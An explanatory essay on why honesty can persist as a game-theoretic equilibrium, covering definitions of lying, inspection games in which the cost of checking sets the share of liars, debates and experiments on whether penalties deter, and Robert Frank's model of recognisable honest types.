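# Why honesty can be an equilibrium: the cost of lying, the value of being known as honest, and the share of liars that checking allows

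## What it means for honesty to be an equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations, such as lying, in which what each person gets depends on what other people do. A lie benefits the liar only if somebody believes it, and people believe what they hear largely because most of it is true, so liars depend on other people's honesty. Some people lie, many do not, and statements still carry information. This is puzzling, because if lying benefits people when others are honest, more people should take it up until nobody believes anybody. Economists, biologists, philosophers and psychologists have all tried to explain what stops lying from spreading further, and at what point.

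An equilibrium, loosely, is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody would gain by being the only one to change. Calling honesty an equilibrium means that honest people would do no better by starting to lie, given how everyone else behaves.

### Lies, deception, omissions and bluffs

Counting liars requires a sharper distinction between lying and deceiving than everyday speech makes. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) draws one for strategic settings. In its model, a sender knows some fact about the world (the "state"), and a receiver has to act without knowing it. Some messages have an accepted meaning of the form "the state belongs to the set A". If the true state is s, such a message is a lie when s is not in A, true when s is in A, and the whole truth when A contains only s.

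Suppose a seller knows that a car has had two accidents. "It has had none" is a lie, and "it has had two" is the whole truth. Sobel classes "it has had at least one" as true but not the whole truth, though some people would call it a lie of omission.

In Sobel's sense, a message deceives if it leaves the receiver with beliefs further from the truth than some other message would have. The seller who admits to "at least one" accident can therefore deceive without lying. Lies can also fail to deceive. If every referee overstates each candidate by one grade, and every reader knows this and subtracts one, the readers still end up with accurate beliefs. A bluff is deception for the sender's own benefit, and it needs no words. A poker player can bluff by betting heavily on a weak hand.

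Philosophers usually add a condition about intent. Under the traditional definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to make a statement one believes false to another person, intending that person to believe it. Silence is not a lie under this definition unless the parties have agreed to use it as a signal. A misleading truth is not a lie either. In one of the entry's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and she answers that he has had mononucleosis for a fortnight. Her answer is true, so it is not a lie, even though she went out with him the night before.

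Sobel's definition of lying leaves out the intent to deceive, so it counts most ironic remarks as lies. In support, he cites an experiment in which Coleman and Kay gave people eight stories that varied whether a statement was false, whether the speaker thought it false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive. All three mattered, but the four stories most often judged to be lies were the four in which the speaker believed the statement false. The dispute matters little here, since people who lie for gain generally do want to be believed.

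Under both definitions, a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. The liar share, meaning the fraction of a population (or of its statements) that is dishonest at a given time, therefore includes unsuccessful liars and their lies. A successful liar is one whose hearer believes the lie and does not catch it. Sobel notes that when sending a message has no direct effect on payoffs, there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which all senders send the same message whatever they know and receivers ignore it. Nearly everyone may then be lying, but nobody is a successful liar, because a receiver who ignores a message cannot be deceived by it. The slide in the opening puzzle therefore ends in an equilibrium, and we still need to explain how a population could settle anywhere else.

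### Payoffs, best replies and populations

A payoff is a number that measures how much a person wants an outcome. When the outcome is uncertain, the expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. A best reply is the choice with the highest expected payoff given what the others do, and in a Nash equilibrium everyone is making a best reply. John Nash proved in his doctoral thesis that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one such equilibrium, provided players can use mixed strategies, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994, *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*).

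Matching Pennies shows why an equilibrium has to allow players to choose at random. Two players each show a coin, and one wins a dollar if the coins match, the other if they differ. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because the loser would always do better by showing the other side. *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (Osborne, 2004) shows that the only equilibrium is for each player to show heads half the time. If the second player does this, the first wins with probability one half whatever she does, so she has no reason to change, and the same holds the other way round. If the second player showed heads less than half the time, the first would always show tails, and the second would then do better to show heads every time.

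Mixed strategies can describe honesty even though few people toss a coin before deciding whether to tell the truth. Osborne points out that a population in which a fraction p always chooses some action is equivalent to one in which each member chooses it with probability p. Somebody who meets a stranger faces the same odds in both. Nash gave this interpretation, which he called "mass action", on the last pages of his thesis and, according to Kuhn and colleagues, in no other publication. He imagined a population for each position in the game, with chance picking who plays, and he expected only an approximate equilibrium in practice because people's information is imperfect. A liar share of 20 percent can therefore mean that one person in five always lies, or that everybody lies one time in five. The expected payoffs are the same in both cases, although the difference would matter a great deal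 to a psychologist.

The population reading adds a requirement. *Finite-Population "Mass-Action" and Evolutionary Stability* (2011) showed that when populations are finite, some equilibria have no counterpart in the population's average play. For mixed equilibria of games with two players and two choices each, the counterpart exists exactly when the equilibrium is neutrally stable, which means roughly that a few newcomers who behave differently cannot earn more than the residents. In what follows, a mixed equilibrium is one in which several behaviours coexist because each earns the same, and a stable population state is a mix that a small group of newcomers cannot overturn by earning more. Members of such a population don't have to reason about the game, as long as behaviour that earns more than the average becomes more common through inheritance, imitation or learning.

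### Two strangers and a joint venture

Suppose two strangers may enter a joint venture. Each first assures the other of doing a fair share of the work. Honest people mean it and cheats do not, so a cheat's assurance is a lie. What a person earns depends on both:

| | Partner is honest | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Person is honest** | 4 | 0 |
| **Person cheats** | 6 | 2 |

Game theorists know this as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Halve every number and it is one of the tables that Osborne uses for that game.

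Now suppose nobody can tell who is honest, so pairs form at random, and let h be the share of honest people. An honest person expects to earn 4h, while a cheat expects 6h + 2(1 − h) = 2 + 4h, which is 2 more whatever h is. With 90 percent of the population honest, honest people earn 3.6 on average and cheats earn 5.6; with 10 percent honest, they earn 0.4 and 2.4. The share of honest people therefore shrinks from any starting point, and in the only equilibrium everybody cheats and earns 2, although everybody would earn 4 if all were honest. Each person who switches from honesty to cheating gains 2 but lowers the partner's earnings by 4, whether the partner is honest (from 4 to 0) or a cheat (from 6 to 2).

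A behaviour shows frequency dependence when its payoff changes with how common it is. The dependence is negative if the payoff falls as the behaviour becomes more common, and positive if it rises. Cheating in the joint venture is a negative case, since a lone cheat among honest people earns 6 and a cheat among cheats earns 2. This fall doesn't stop lying from spreading, because the payoff to honesty falls just as fast, from 4 to 0. For the spread to stop, the *advantage* of lying over honesty has to shrink to zero while some honest people are left.

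In some games, two types of people can coexist in a stable mix. *Explaining Tastes*, a chapter of a teaching manual in microeconomics, describes a population of friendly and aggressive people who meet at random. A friendly person earns 3 with a friendly partner and 1 with an aggressive one, while an aggressive person earns 5 with a friendly partner and nothing with an aggressive one. If r is the friendly share, friendly people expect 1 + 2r and aggressive people expect 5r, which are equal when r is one third. This mix is stable. If half the population were friendly, aggressive people would earn 2.5 and friendly people 2, so the aggressive share would grow. If only a fifth were friendly, aggressive people would earn 1 and friendly people 1.4, so the aggressive share would shrink. In the joint venture, by contrast, a person facing a cheat does better to cheat as well (2 instead of 0), whereas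 a person facing an aggressive partner in this game does better to be friendly (1 instead of 0). Friendly people therefore earn more than aggressive ones when they are rare.

Equal payoffs do not guarantee stability, however. If the reward for two honest partners in the joint venture rises from 4 to 8 and the other payoffs stay the same, honest people expect 8h and cheats still expect 2 + 4h, so the two are equal at h = ½. When 60 percent of people are honest, honesty earns 4.8 against 4.4 for cheating and spreads, but when 40 percent are honest, it earns 3.2 against 3.6 and declines. Half and half is therefore a mixed equilibrium, but any small disturbance would upset it. The population ends up all honest if it starts more than half honest, and all cheating if it starts less than half honest.

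These calculations all assume that people choose by expected payoff, and there is some evidence that they do not. Osborne describes experiments on imaginary lotteries worth millions of dollars, in which a significant fraction of subjects made choices that no expected payoff could represent. Such choices were rare when the stakes were small enough for researchers to pay. The bleak result for the joint venture still holds, because cheating earns more against either kind of partner, whatever the odds of meeting each. The exact point at which a mixed population settles is more open to the objection, because it depends on expected payoffs.

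### Everyone, some, or each

Three claims are easy to confuse: that everyone is honest in equilibrium, that some people are, and that each person does best by being honest.

In the friendly and aggressive population, a steady third of the members are friendly, but none of them does better than an aggressive neighbour. Both earn 5/3, because if friendliness earned more, the others would take it up. An argument that explains a steady proportion of honest people in this way accounts for some people being honest, but gives no individual a reason to be. The honest members may even be committed types, who are honest whatever the payoff, while the rest are strategic types, who lie when they gain by it. Such a commitment can last in a population where people imitate those who do well, provided that those who have it earn as much as those who do not.

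Whether each person does best to be honest usually depends on what everyone else does. In the joint venture with the reward of 8, honesty is the best reply for anyone who expects more than half of potential partners to be honest, and a mistake for anyone who expects fewer. The claim that honesty is best whatever others do is far stronger. It would require honesty to earn more than cheating even against cheats, and it fails in every example above. In the friendly person's example it fails for the opposite reason, because friendliness does better than aggression against aggressive people but worse against friendly ones.

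The number of lies told is a poor guide to how much people learn from one another. Even when everyone is honest, people can learn less than it seems. Sobel returns to a model he published with Vincent Crawford in 1982, in which the sender always wants a somewhat higher action than would suit the receiver, like an adviser who wants every client to invest a little too much. In every equilibrium of that model, the sender sometimes withholds part of the truth. But a sender could produce any equilibrium outcome without lying, by making vague statements such as "the return will be between 3 and 8 percent". And because words in such a model mean whatever receivers take them to mean, a sender could also produce any informative outcome with lies, as long as receivers interpret them correctly.

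### What could keep honest people in business

In the original joint venture, the assumptions all work against an honest person. Nobody can tell honest people from cheaters, the partners never meet again, and a false assurance is as easy to give as a true one. Relaxing these assumptions introduces five forces that might keep cheating from becoming universal.

Checking is any costly effort to find out whether a statement or a person is honest. It can expose cheats, but is worth the trouble only while there are enough of them to find. Recognition lets honest people choose each other as partners and leave the cheats to themselves, which is why Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, saw an advantage in being known as someone who blushes when lying. With reputation, a cheat gains 2 today but loses the ventures that others will refuse tomorrow. Lying can carry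 a cost in guilt or in the expense of a convincing false signal, and a large enough cost cancels the gain even if nobody finds out. Pretending to be honest also takes effort that honest people are spared, because a cheat has to work out what an honest person would do and then do it whenever someone might be watching.

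## How checking sets the share of liars

Checking statements discourages lying, but a listener who checks every one spends effort on many checks that find nothing. Game theorists study this trade-off with the inspection game, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and another decides whether to spend effort on an inspection. Most of the literature concerns crime and policing, but the game applies equally well to lying, with the speaker as the potential offender and the listener as the inspector.

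### The game and its equilibrium

A speaker tells the truth or lies. The listener cannot tell which, and either believes the statement at once or pays c to check it first. A check exposes a lie with probability d. An undetected lie costs the listener L. The liar gains G if the listener believes the lie and loses P if a check exposes it. An honest speaker gains and loses nothing.

Write p for the liar share and q for the share of statements that listeners check. A listener who does not check expects to lose pL. One who checks pays c and still loses L whenever a lie slips through, which makes an expected loss of c + p(1 − d)L. Checking is therefore worthwhile if pdL is greater than c, and listeners are indifferent when the liar share is

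p* = c/(dL).

A liar faces exposure with probability qd, and so expects (1 − qd)G − qdP, or G − qd(G + P). This equals the honest speaker's zero when the checking rate is

q* = G/(d(G + P)).

In equilibrium both conditions hold. A lie then escapes detection with probability 1 − q*d = P/(G + P), so the share of successful liars is p*·P/(G + P).

Suppose that a check costs 1 and never misses a lie (d = 1), that an undetected lie costs the listener 20, and that a liar gains 10 from success and loses 30 on exposure. Then 5 percent of speakers lie, listeners check 25 percent of statements, and 3.75 percent of speakers lie successfully. If the share of liars rose to 8 percent, a check would save 1.6 on average and cost 1, so listeners would check more and lying would lose money. If the share fell to 2 percent, a check would save 0.4 on average, so listeners would stop checking and lying would become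 profitable again.

If checking costs anything at all, universal honesty is not an equilibrium of this game. If nobody lied, checking would waste money, so nobody would check, and the first person to lie would gain 10 at no risk. The share of liars shrinks towards zero as c does, but it reaches zero only when checks are free.

The mixed equilibrium breaks down, and everybody lies, in two cases. If c is greater than dL, checking is never worthwhile. If G is greater than d(G + P), lying is worthwhile even when listeners check everything. Listeners also need a reason to listen, since they could ignore speakers, as in Sobel's babbling equilibrium. In the example, a listener loses an average of 1 per statement to the risk of lies, partly through checking and partly through losses from lies. Since 95% of statements are true, listening is worthwhile only if a true statement is worth at least 1/0.95,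 or about 1.05.

### Heavier penalties and cheaper checks

The table changes one number at a time.

| | Speakers who lie | Statements checked | Speakers who lie successfully | Listener's expected loss per statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5% | 25% | 3.75% | 1 |
| Penalty doubled to 60 | 5% | 14.3% | 4.29% | 1 |
| Cost of a check halved to 0.5 | 2.5% | 25% | 1.88% | 0.5 |
| Detection probability halved to 0.5 | 10% | 50% | 7.5% | 2 |

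Doubling the penalty does not change the share of liars, because P does not appear in the listener's calculation. The heavier penalty discourages lying at first, but when fewer people lie, listeners find less to catch and check less often. They keep cutting back until lying is as attractive as before, which happens at a checking rate of 14.3 percent. As many people lie as before, and slightly more of them succeed because there are fewer checks. Listeners are no better off, since their losses from lies rise by as much as they save on checks.

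When the penalty doubles, exposed lies fall from 1.25 percent of statements to 0.71 percent. Someone who counted only exposed lies would wrongly conclude that the higher penalty had deterred lying.

By contrast, halving the cost of a check, c, halves the share of liars but leaves the checking rate at 25 percent, because that rate depends only on what liars stand to gain and lose.

If people differ in what they gain by lying, the share of liars can settle at c/(dL) without anyone aiming for it. Suppose that gains are spread evenly between 0 and 12. If listeners check 27.5 percent of statements, lying is worthwhile only for people who would gain more than 11.4, and they make up 5 percent of the population. That share is still c/(dL), even though these people strictly prefer to lie and everyone else strictly prefers to be honest, so people are no longer indifferent between the two. As before,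 a heavier penalty lowers the checking rate and leaves the same 5 percent lying.

### Adding people who never lie

So far every speaker has been a strategic type, but a share h of the population may instead be committed types, who never lie. With the original numbers, listeners stop checking once fewer than 5 percent of speakers lie. If 80 percent of speakers are committed, the other 20 percent can still keep the share of liars at 5 percent by each lying a quarter of the time. The strategic types therefore lie more often than they would without the committed types, while the overall share of liars and the checking rate stay the same.

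Checking becomes unnecessary only when h exceeds 1 − c/(dL), here 95 percent. If 96 percent are committed, the remaining 4 percent can lie all the time and a check still costs more than it saves. Listeners then believe everything and lose an average of 0.8 per statement instead of 1. The share of liars falls from 5 to 4 percent, but every lie now succeeds, so the share of successful liars rises slightly, from 3.75 percent in the original equilibrium to 4 percent.

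Such a population would not last if people imitated those who did well, because each liar would gain 10 while the committed types gained nothing. The share of committed types would fall back to 95 percent. Below that level, checking resumes and reduces the average gain from lying to zero, so committed types earn as much as everyone else and imitation no longer reduces their share. The inspection game therefore allows committed honesty to persist at any share up to 95 percent, but does not predict which. Frank's model, in which people pay to examine a partner's character before a venture, predicts a specific share, 75 percent honest in his example.

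### Do penalties really make no difference?

*The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (Tsebelis 1989) applied this reasoning to crime and began a long dispute. Tsebelis criticized the economic theory of deterrence associated with Gary Becker, in which people deciding whether to commit a crime weigh the gain against the penalty and the chance of being caught. He compared deciding whether to take an umbrella when it may rain with deciding whether to speed when the police may be nearby. Unlike the chance of rain, the chance of meeting the police depends on how many people choose to take the risk. People who treat an opponent like the weather commit what he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, named after the castaway who thought he was alone until he found a footprint.

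In Tsebelis's game, the police prefer to enforce the law only when people are breaking it. Let m be what the police lose by enforcing a law that nobody is breaking, and v what they gain by enforcing it when somebody is. The equilibrium frequency of offences is m/(m + v). In the lying example, m is 1 and v is 19, which gives 5 percent again. The formula includes neither the penalty nor any reward for obeying the law. Tsebelis concluded that welfare programmes meant to make crime less attractive would also reduce enforcement and leave crime unchanged. He accepted that a heavier penalty could reduce crime in the short run, before the police adjusted, but maintained that the equilibrium result held "under a wide variety of conditions" (Tsebelis 1990).

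Critics soon responded, but Weissing and Ostrom (1991) judged in *Crime and Punishment* that his general case for using game theory instead of decision theory had held up. The claim about penalties is more vulnerable because it depends on details of the game.

The effect of raising the penalty depends partly on the size of the increase. Suppose that a check exposes only one lie in five and that an undetected lie gains the liar 10. With a penalty of 30, a liar who is certain to be checked still expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so everybody lies. Raising the penalty to 60 lowers that payoff to −4, and the share of liars drops from 100 to 25 percent. Further increases don't change the share.

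The share of liars also depends on who receives the penalty. If exposed liars pay it to the listener as compensation, a check is worth more, and the share becomes c/(d(L + P)). The share is then 2 percent with a penalty of 30 and 1.25 percent with a penalty of 60. In *Does Punishment Matter?*, Pradiptyo (2007) rebuilt Tsebelis's game using empirical studies of criminal justice, split the payoffs into their components, and found that severity may affect offending after all.

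The order of moves makes a larger difference. In the basic game, neither side knows what the other has chosen. If speakers can see whether a listener is checking before they decide what to say, the listener does best to check every time, at a cost of 1 per statement, and nobody lies. A listener who can commit in advance to a checking rate does better still. Announcing that 26 percent of statements will be checked is enough to make lying unprofitable, and it costs only 0.26 per statement. Penalties now matter a great deal, because a listener who can check only 15 percent of statements deters nobody when the penalty is 30 and everybody when it is 60.

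A promise to check is hard to keep, because once everybody is honest, each check is a waste, and a listener whose checks nobody can observe will be tempted to skip them. Even a visible commitment may be fragile. *Signaling Games with Costly Monitoring* (Bearman, 2023) recounts Kyle Bagwell's 1995 argument about leaders and followers. If followers sometimes misperceive the leader's move, they will dismiss any unexpected move as a misperception, so the leader can deviate without consequence and the commitment loses its effect. Van Damme and Hurkens replied that this result depends on players never randomising. With mixed strategies, an equilibrium close to the committed outcome survives as long as errors are rare.

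People who deal with each other repeatedly can reach a similar result without an announcement. In a 1990 exchange with Tsebelis, William Bianco proposed that the two sides could strike a deal in which one doesn't offend and the other doesn't inspect. Both are better off, and the threat of returning to the old pattern keeps them to the deal. With a heavier penalty, the deal requires fewer future meetings. Tsebelis replied that such deals were plausible only in small towns, and Rauhut and Junker agreed in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (2009). The objection is reasonable for motorists and traffic police, but it is weaker for lying, because much of what people hear comes from relatives and colleagues, whom they may check less as trust grows.

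A population may not settle at the mixed equilibrium. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) models citizens and inspectors who imitate peers with higher payoffs. In very large populations, crime and inspection rise and fall in endless cycles. Crime spreads while inspectors are idle, which makes inspection profitable. Inspection then spreads, crime declines, and inspectors become idle again. Averaged over a whole cycle, both rates equal those of the mixed equilibrium, so penalties still have no effect on average crime, though they do affect the swings around that average. In one example with a very heavy penalty, nearly all citizens were criminals at the peak of the cycle.

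Small populations behave differently because a behaviour can die out by chance, and then nobody is left to imitate. Ishikawa and Fontanari ran 100,000 simulations for each setting with 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors. Crime almost always died out when the penalty was either very large or barely above the gain from crime, and was most likely to take over at penalties in between. When inspectors were extremely scarce, the size of the penalty made no difference, and a population that began with little crime tended to end with every citizen committing crimes, because inspecting died out first.

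These results show penalties working only under special assumptions. In the model, nobody tries a behaviour that has disappeared, but someone in an honest society could start lying at any time. The benefit of very heavy penalties also depends on how the model scales imitation. It divides every payoff difference by the largest one possible in either group, so a huge penalty for citizens makes *inspectors* slower to change their behaviour.

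### Inspection games in the laboratory

Heiko Rauhut tested Tsebelis's prediction with 196 people. He described the results in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) and in work with Marcel Junker. Participants at the University of Leipzig first earned money in a quiz, then played 30 rounds in changing groups of four. Each group had two people who could steal from each other and two inspectors, each assigned to one of them. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspection cost 5 points and brought a reward of 10 if it uncovered a theft. A thief who was caught was fined 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. Some sessions began with the low fine and the others with the high one.

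In equilibrium the theft rate equals the cost of an inspection divided by the reward, so it should be 50 percent under either fine. The inspection rate equals the gain from theft divided by the fine. A thief who paid the fine kept the 5 points, so the fine corresponds to G + P in the lying game. The observed ranges in the table, taken from Rauhut and Junker, cover the middle half of the averages for each round.

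| | Predicted | Observed, low fine first | Observed, high fine first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, low fine | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, high fine | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, low fine | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, high fine | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

Inspectors inspected less when the fine was high, as Tsebelis predicted, but the change was much smaller than he predicted. Theft also fell, which he did not predict for the long run. Inspections had not dropped enough to make theft profitable under the high fine. At the observed inspection rates, a theft lost roughly 3 to 9 points on average under the high fine, compared with a gain of between 1 and 2 under the low one.

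Rauhut and Junker attributed this to limited rationality. In their simulations, fully calculating agents reproduced the equilibrium averages, while agents whose decisions were about half calculation and half chance came close to the human data. They concluded that punishment deters crime because people reason imperfectly. The participants may instead have run out of time to adjust. Each fine lasted only 15 rounds, players saw only the choices of the people they met, and Rauhut found that they learned slowly. Tsebelis had allowed for deterrence in the short run, so the experiment is a better test of how fast people adjust than of what behavior they would eventually settle into.

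*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut 2015) tested the other half of the theory with 200 participants. Stronger incentives to inspect should reduce crime without increasing inspection, just as a lower cost of checking should reduce lying without increasing checking in the lying game. Crime did fall, but inspections also rose. In both experiments, people responded to the other side's incentives, as the theory predicts, but also to their own, which they should not do in equilibrium.

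*Encouraging compliance* (Nosenzo et al., 2014) compared fines with bonuses. In its game, the standard prediction is that fines for offenders reduce offending, while bonuses for people who comply increase it. This makes sense if the inspecting authority collects the fines and pays the bonuses. In the lying game, a listener who had to pay 1 to every honest speaker after a check would have less reason to check, and the share of liars would rise from 5 to 9.5 percent. In the experiment, fines were effective.

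More recent evidence casts doubt on the link between penalties and checking. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) put 675 people into groups of three. One member could take 1,500 points intended for the German Red Cross. Another, the enforcer, chose a detection probability between 25 and 85 percent, with higher probabilities costing more. Depending on the treatment, the third member, the enforcer or a random draw set the sanction. The potential taker knew the sanction but not the detection probability.

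When a person had chosen the sanction, enforcers picked higher detection probabilities at higher sanctions, the reverse of what happens in the inspection game. This pattern did not appear when the sanction was set at random. About a third of potential takers expected more checking at higher sanctions, about a third expected less, and on average their beliefs hardly changed with the sanction. They still took less often when the sanction was higher.

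These enforcers, however, could not gain money by catching anyone. They paid for detection because they cared about the charity or wanted to punish, and they played only once, so they had no incentive or opportunity to adjust towards an equilibrium. The findings on belief are more relevant to lying. Tsebelis's argument requires offenders to notice eventually that checks have become rarer. If they judge by the penalty alone, as the takers in this experiment seem to have done, a heavier penalty could keep deterring them even after checks become rarer.

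### When many people hear the same lie

A newspaper article or a job applicant's CV may have many readers, and one reader who exposes a lie protects all the others. Each reader would therefore prefer that someone else do the checking.

Suppose the original numbers still hold, but n listeners hear the same statement, each with 20 to lose, and a single check exposes the lie to everyone. The speaker cares only about s, the chance that nobody checks, and is indifferent between lying and telling the truth when sG = (1 − s)P. So s is 75 percent however large the audience is. Each listener checks 13.4 percent of the time when there are two listeners, and 2.8 percent when there are ten.

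A listener's own check makes a difference only if none of the others checks, which happens with probability s^((n−1)/n). The liar share at which a check is worth its cost therefore rises to

p* = c/(L·s^((n−1)/n)).

The share of liars is 5.8 percent with two listeners and 6.5 percent with ten, and approaches 6.7 percent in a very large audience. Free-riding makes lying only moderately more common, because listeners become more willing to check as lies multiply. Penalties also regain some effect. In a very large audience, doubling the penalty P lowers the share of liars from 6.7 to 5.8 percent, although successful lies stay at 5 percent.

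The damage is far greater when a fixed loss is spread over the audience. If ten people share a loss of 20, each has 2 at stake, and the share of liars rises to 65 percent. With sixteen or more people, the share is 100 percent. With more than twenty, nobody checks, even though one check costing 1 would save the group 20.

Groups can avoid this by having one person check for everyone. Ten listeners with 20 each at stake could together lose 200, so a check on behalf of all of them is worthwhile whenever the share of liars is above 0.5 percent. Auditors and examiners do this kind of work, but they rarely bear the losses themselves, so the share of liars depends on how well their employers reward them for finding lies.

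### Paying to see a signal

Checking can also mean paying to see a signal, for instance by reading a reference. Bearman studied signalling games in which the receiver must pay a small cost to see the sender's message, and decides whether to pay without knowing what the sender has chosen. The work started from an argument by Tommaso Denti about pooling equilibria, in which every type of sender sends the same message. A receiver who expects to learn nothing from a message will not pay even a tiny amount to see it, so the cost might destroy any equilibrium that relies on the receiver's reaction to an unusual message.

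A game that In-Koo Cho and David Kreps published in 1987 shows when this happens. Anne is strong with probability 90 percent and weak otherwise. Bob wants to fight her only if she is weak, but he can see only what she has for breakfast. She prefers beer if she is strong and quiche if she is weak. Having her preferred breakfast is worth 1 to her and avoiding a fight is worth 2, while Bob gets 1 for making the right decision. In one equilibrium, Anne drinks beer whether she is strong or weak, because Bob would fight her if she ate quiche.

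Now suppose that Bob must pay c to see the breakfast. If he never looked, weak Anne would eat quiche, and looking would then be worth the cost. In equilibrium both randomize, as in the inspection game. Bob looks half the time, and weak Anne eats quiche with probability 10c. If c is 0.01, she eats quiche one time in ten, and as c approaches zero, the outcome approaches the original equilibrium. If c is above 0.1, Bob never looks.

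The game has another pooling equilibrium, in which both types eat quiche because Bob would fight a beer drinker. Any small cost of checking eliminates this equilibrium. Only strong Anne could gain by switching to beer, so Bob should infer that a beer drinker is strong and not fight her, which leaves him no reason to incur the cost of checking her type.

Bearman gave a general condition for a pooling equilibrium to survive, based on its index, a number from topology that helps to show whether an equilibrium persists when payoffs change slightly. If the index is not zero, there is a mixed equilibrium close to the pooling one when the cost of monitoring is low enough. Some pooling equilibria with an index of zero also survive. Survival is not always good for honesty, though. Bob can see what Anne eats for breakfast but not whether she is strong, so his checks give weak Anne a reason to keep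 pretending to be strong. She eats what she likes more often when checking costs him more.

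## Honest people who can be recognised at a cost

A person can try to judge a stranger's character instead of checking what the stranger says. Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell University, used this idea to explain honesty in his 1987 article and in a 1988 book, *Passions Within Reason*. A conscience is a handicap in any single deal because it stops a person from taking an easy gain. But if other people can see that someone has a conscience, they will offer that person deals that they refuse to others.

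### Why a conscience could pay

Frank started from the commitment problem, in which people would gain by binding themselves to do something they will later not want to do. 鵜野 (Uno, 2021), in a Japanese review of Frank's article, *道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか*, retells an extreme case from Thomas Schelling. A kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim gladly promises silence, but both know that the victim will have no reason to keep the promise once free, so the kidnapper kills somebody he would rather release. Schelling's solution was for the victim to confess to a crime, or to commit one in front of the kidnapper, who could then reveal it if the victim talked.

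The joint venture poses the same problem with less at stake. Both partners would gain if they could commit to doing their share, but each has a reason to cheat once the work begins. A person who would feel bad enough about cheating is already committed, even without the threat of blackmail.

But the partner has to know this, and saying "I have a conscience" doesn't help, since a cheat would say it too. Frank looked to signs that people do not choose to give, such as tone of voice, eye movements and, in his best-known example, blushing. A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but Frank argued that a reputation as a blusher can be a great advantage in situations that require trust. An employer choosing a manager for a distant branch, where nobody can audit the till, might well prefer the candidate who cannot lie without blushing.

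The argument applies to a single venture in which nobody can punish a cheat afterwards, so it does not depend on the partners meeting again. The honest people in the venture are committed types.

### Scrutiny in the joint venture

In the original joint venture, cheats took over because nobody could tell them from honest people. Honest people earned 4 with each other and nothing with a cheat. Now suppose that an honest person can pay 1 to scrutinise possible partners, and that this scrutiny is always accurate. An honest person who pays finds an honest partner and earns 4 − 1 = 3. One who accepts the first comer earns 4h on average, where h is the honest share of the population. Scrutiny is therefore worth its cost if 4h is less than 3, that is, if fewer than 75 percent of people are honest.

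| Honest share | Honest person who scrutinises | Honest person who does not | Cheat | Honest share then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 2 | 2 | rises |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8 | 2 | rises |
| 80% | 3 | 3.2 | 5.2 | falls |
| 90% | 3 | 3.6 | 5.6 | falls |

When fewer than 75 percent of people are honest, all honest people scrutinise, so cheats can pair only with each other and earn 2. When more than 75 percent are honest, honest people stop scrutinising, and cheats exploit them. The honest share therefore moves towards 75 percent from both sides.

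The population can stay three quarters honest if two thirds of the honest people scrutinise and the rest pair with the first person they meet. Honest people then earn 3 on average, whether or not they scrutinise. A cheat has a one in four chance (¾ × ⅓) of first meeting an honest person who does not scrutinise, and then earns 6. Otherwise the cheat ends up with another cheat and earns 2, so cheats also average 3. Both groups average 1 less than people in a population without cheats, and 1 more than people in a population without honest people.

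More generally, let s be the cost of scrutiny and B the amount that an honest person loses by working with a cheat instead of an honest partner. Scrutiny is worthwhile if (1 − h)B is greater than s, so the share of cheats settles at s/B, here 1/4. This is the ratio c/(dL) from the inspection game when scrutiny never misses a cheat. The gain from cheating again has no effect on the share of cheats. If a cheat could earn 10 from an honest partner instead of 6, a quarter of the population would still cheat, but the share of honest people who scrutinise would rise from two in three to five in six.

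If the cost of scrutiny falls to 0.5, the share of people who cheat falls to 12.5 percent. In *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, a short teaching text, Frank imagines the extreme case in which every cheat is born with a letter D on the forehead. Cheats would then have to deal with one another, and would die out. If scrutiny costs more than 2, honest people who pay for it earn less than cheats do among themselves, and honesty disappears. In this example, scrutiny therefore keeps either at least half the population honest or no one.

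Treating the cost of scrutiny as fixed ignores how much harder it is to find an honest partner when few people are honest. Collins (2012) observes in a review of the book, *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, that when almost everyone cheats, the few honest people will put great effort into finding each other. Suppose that each candidate costs 0.75 to examine. When 75 percent of people are honest, finding an honest partner takes 1⅓ examinations on average and costs 1, as before. When 10 percent are honest, it takes ten examinations and costs 7.5, far more than the venture is worth. Honest people now earn more than cheats only if they already make up more than 37.5 percent of the population. Below that level they do worse than cheats, or at best work alone. Scrutiny can sustain honesty, but something else, perhaps cooperation within families, would have to make it common first.

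### When honest people and cheats look alike

Assuming that scrutiny never errs is a simplification. In Frank's 1987 article, each person gives off a signal, in effect a score for how trustworthy they look. The score depends partly on whether they are honest or a cheat and partly on chance. In the version that 鵜野 works out, cheats score between 0 and 4, with an average of 2, and honest people score between 1 and 5, with an average of 3. Anyone above 4 must be honest and anyone below 1 must be a cheat, but a score in between could belong to either.

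How far to trust such a score depends on how many honest people there are. If f_H and f_D are the frequencies of a given score among honest people and cheats, the probability that its owner is honest is

P = h·f_H / (h·f_H + (1 − h)·f_D).

A person with a score of 3 has a 44 percent chance of being honest when 30 percent of the population is honest, and an 81 percent chance when 70 percent is.

People in this version can also decline the venture and do a more limited job that needs no trust and pays 2. An honest person expects 4P from the venture, where P is the probability that the partner is honest, and so accepts only partners for whom P is at least 1/2. Everybody wants a partner with a high score, so people pair up in order of score, starting with the highest. A trustworthy appearance therefore benefits honest and dishonest people alike.

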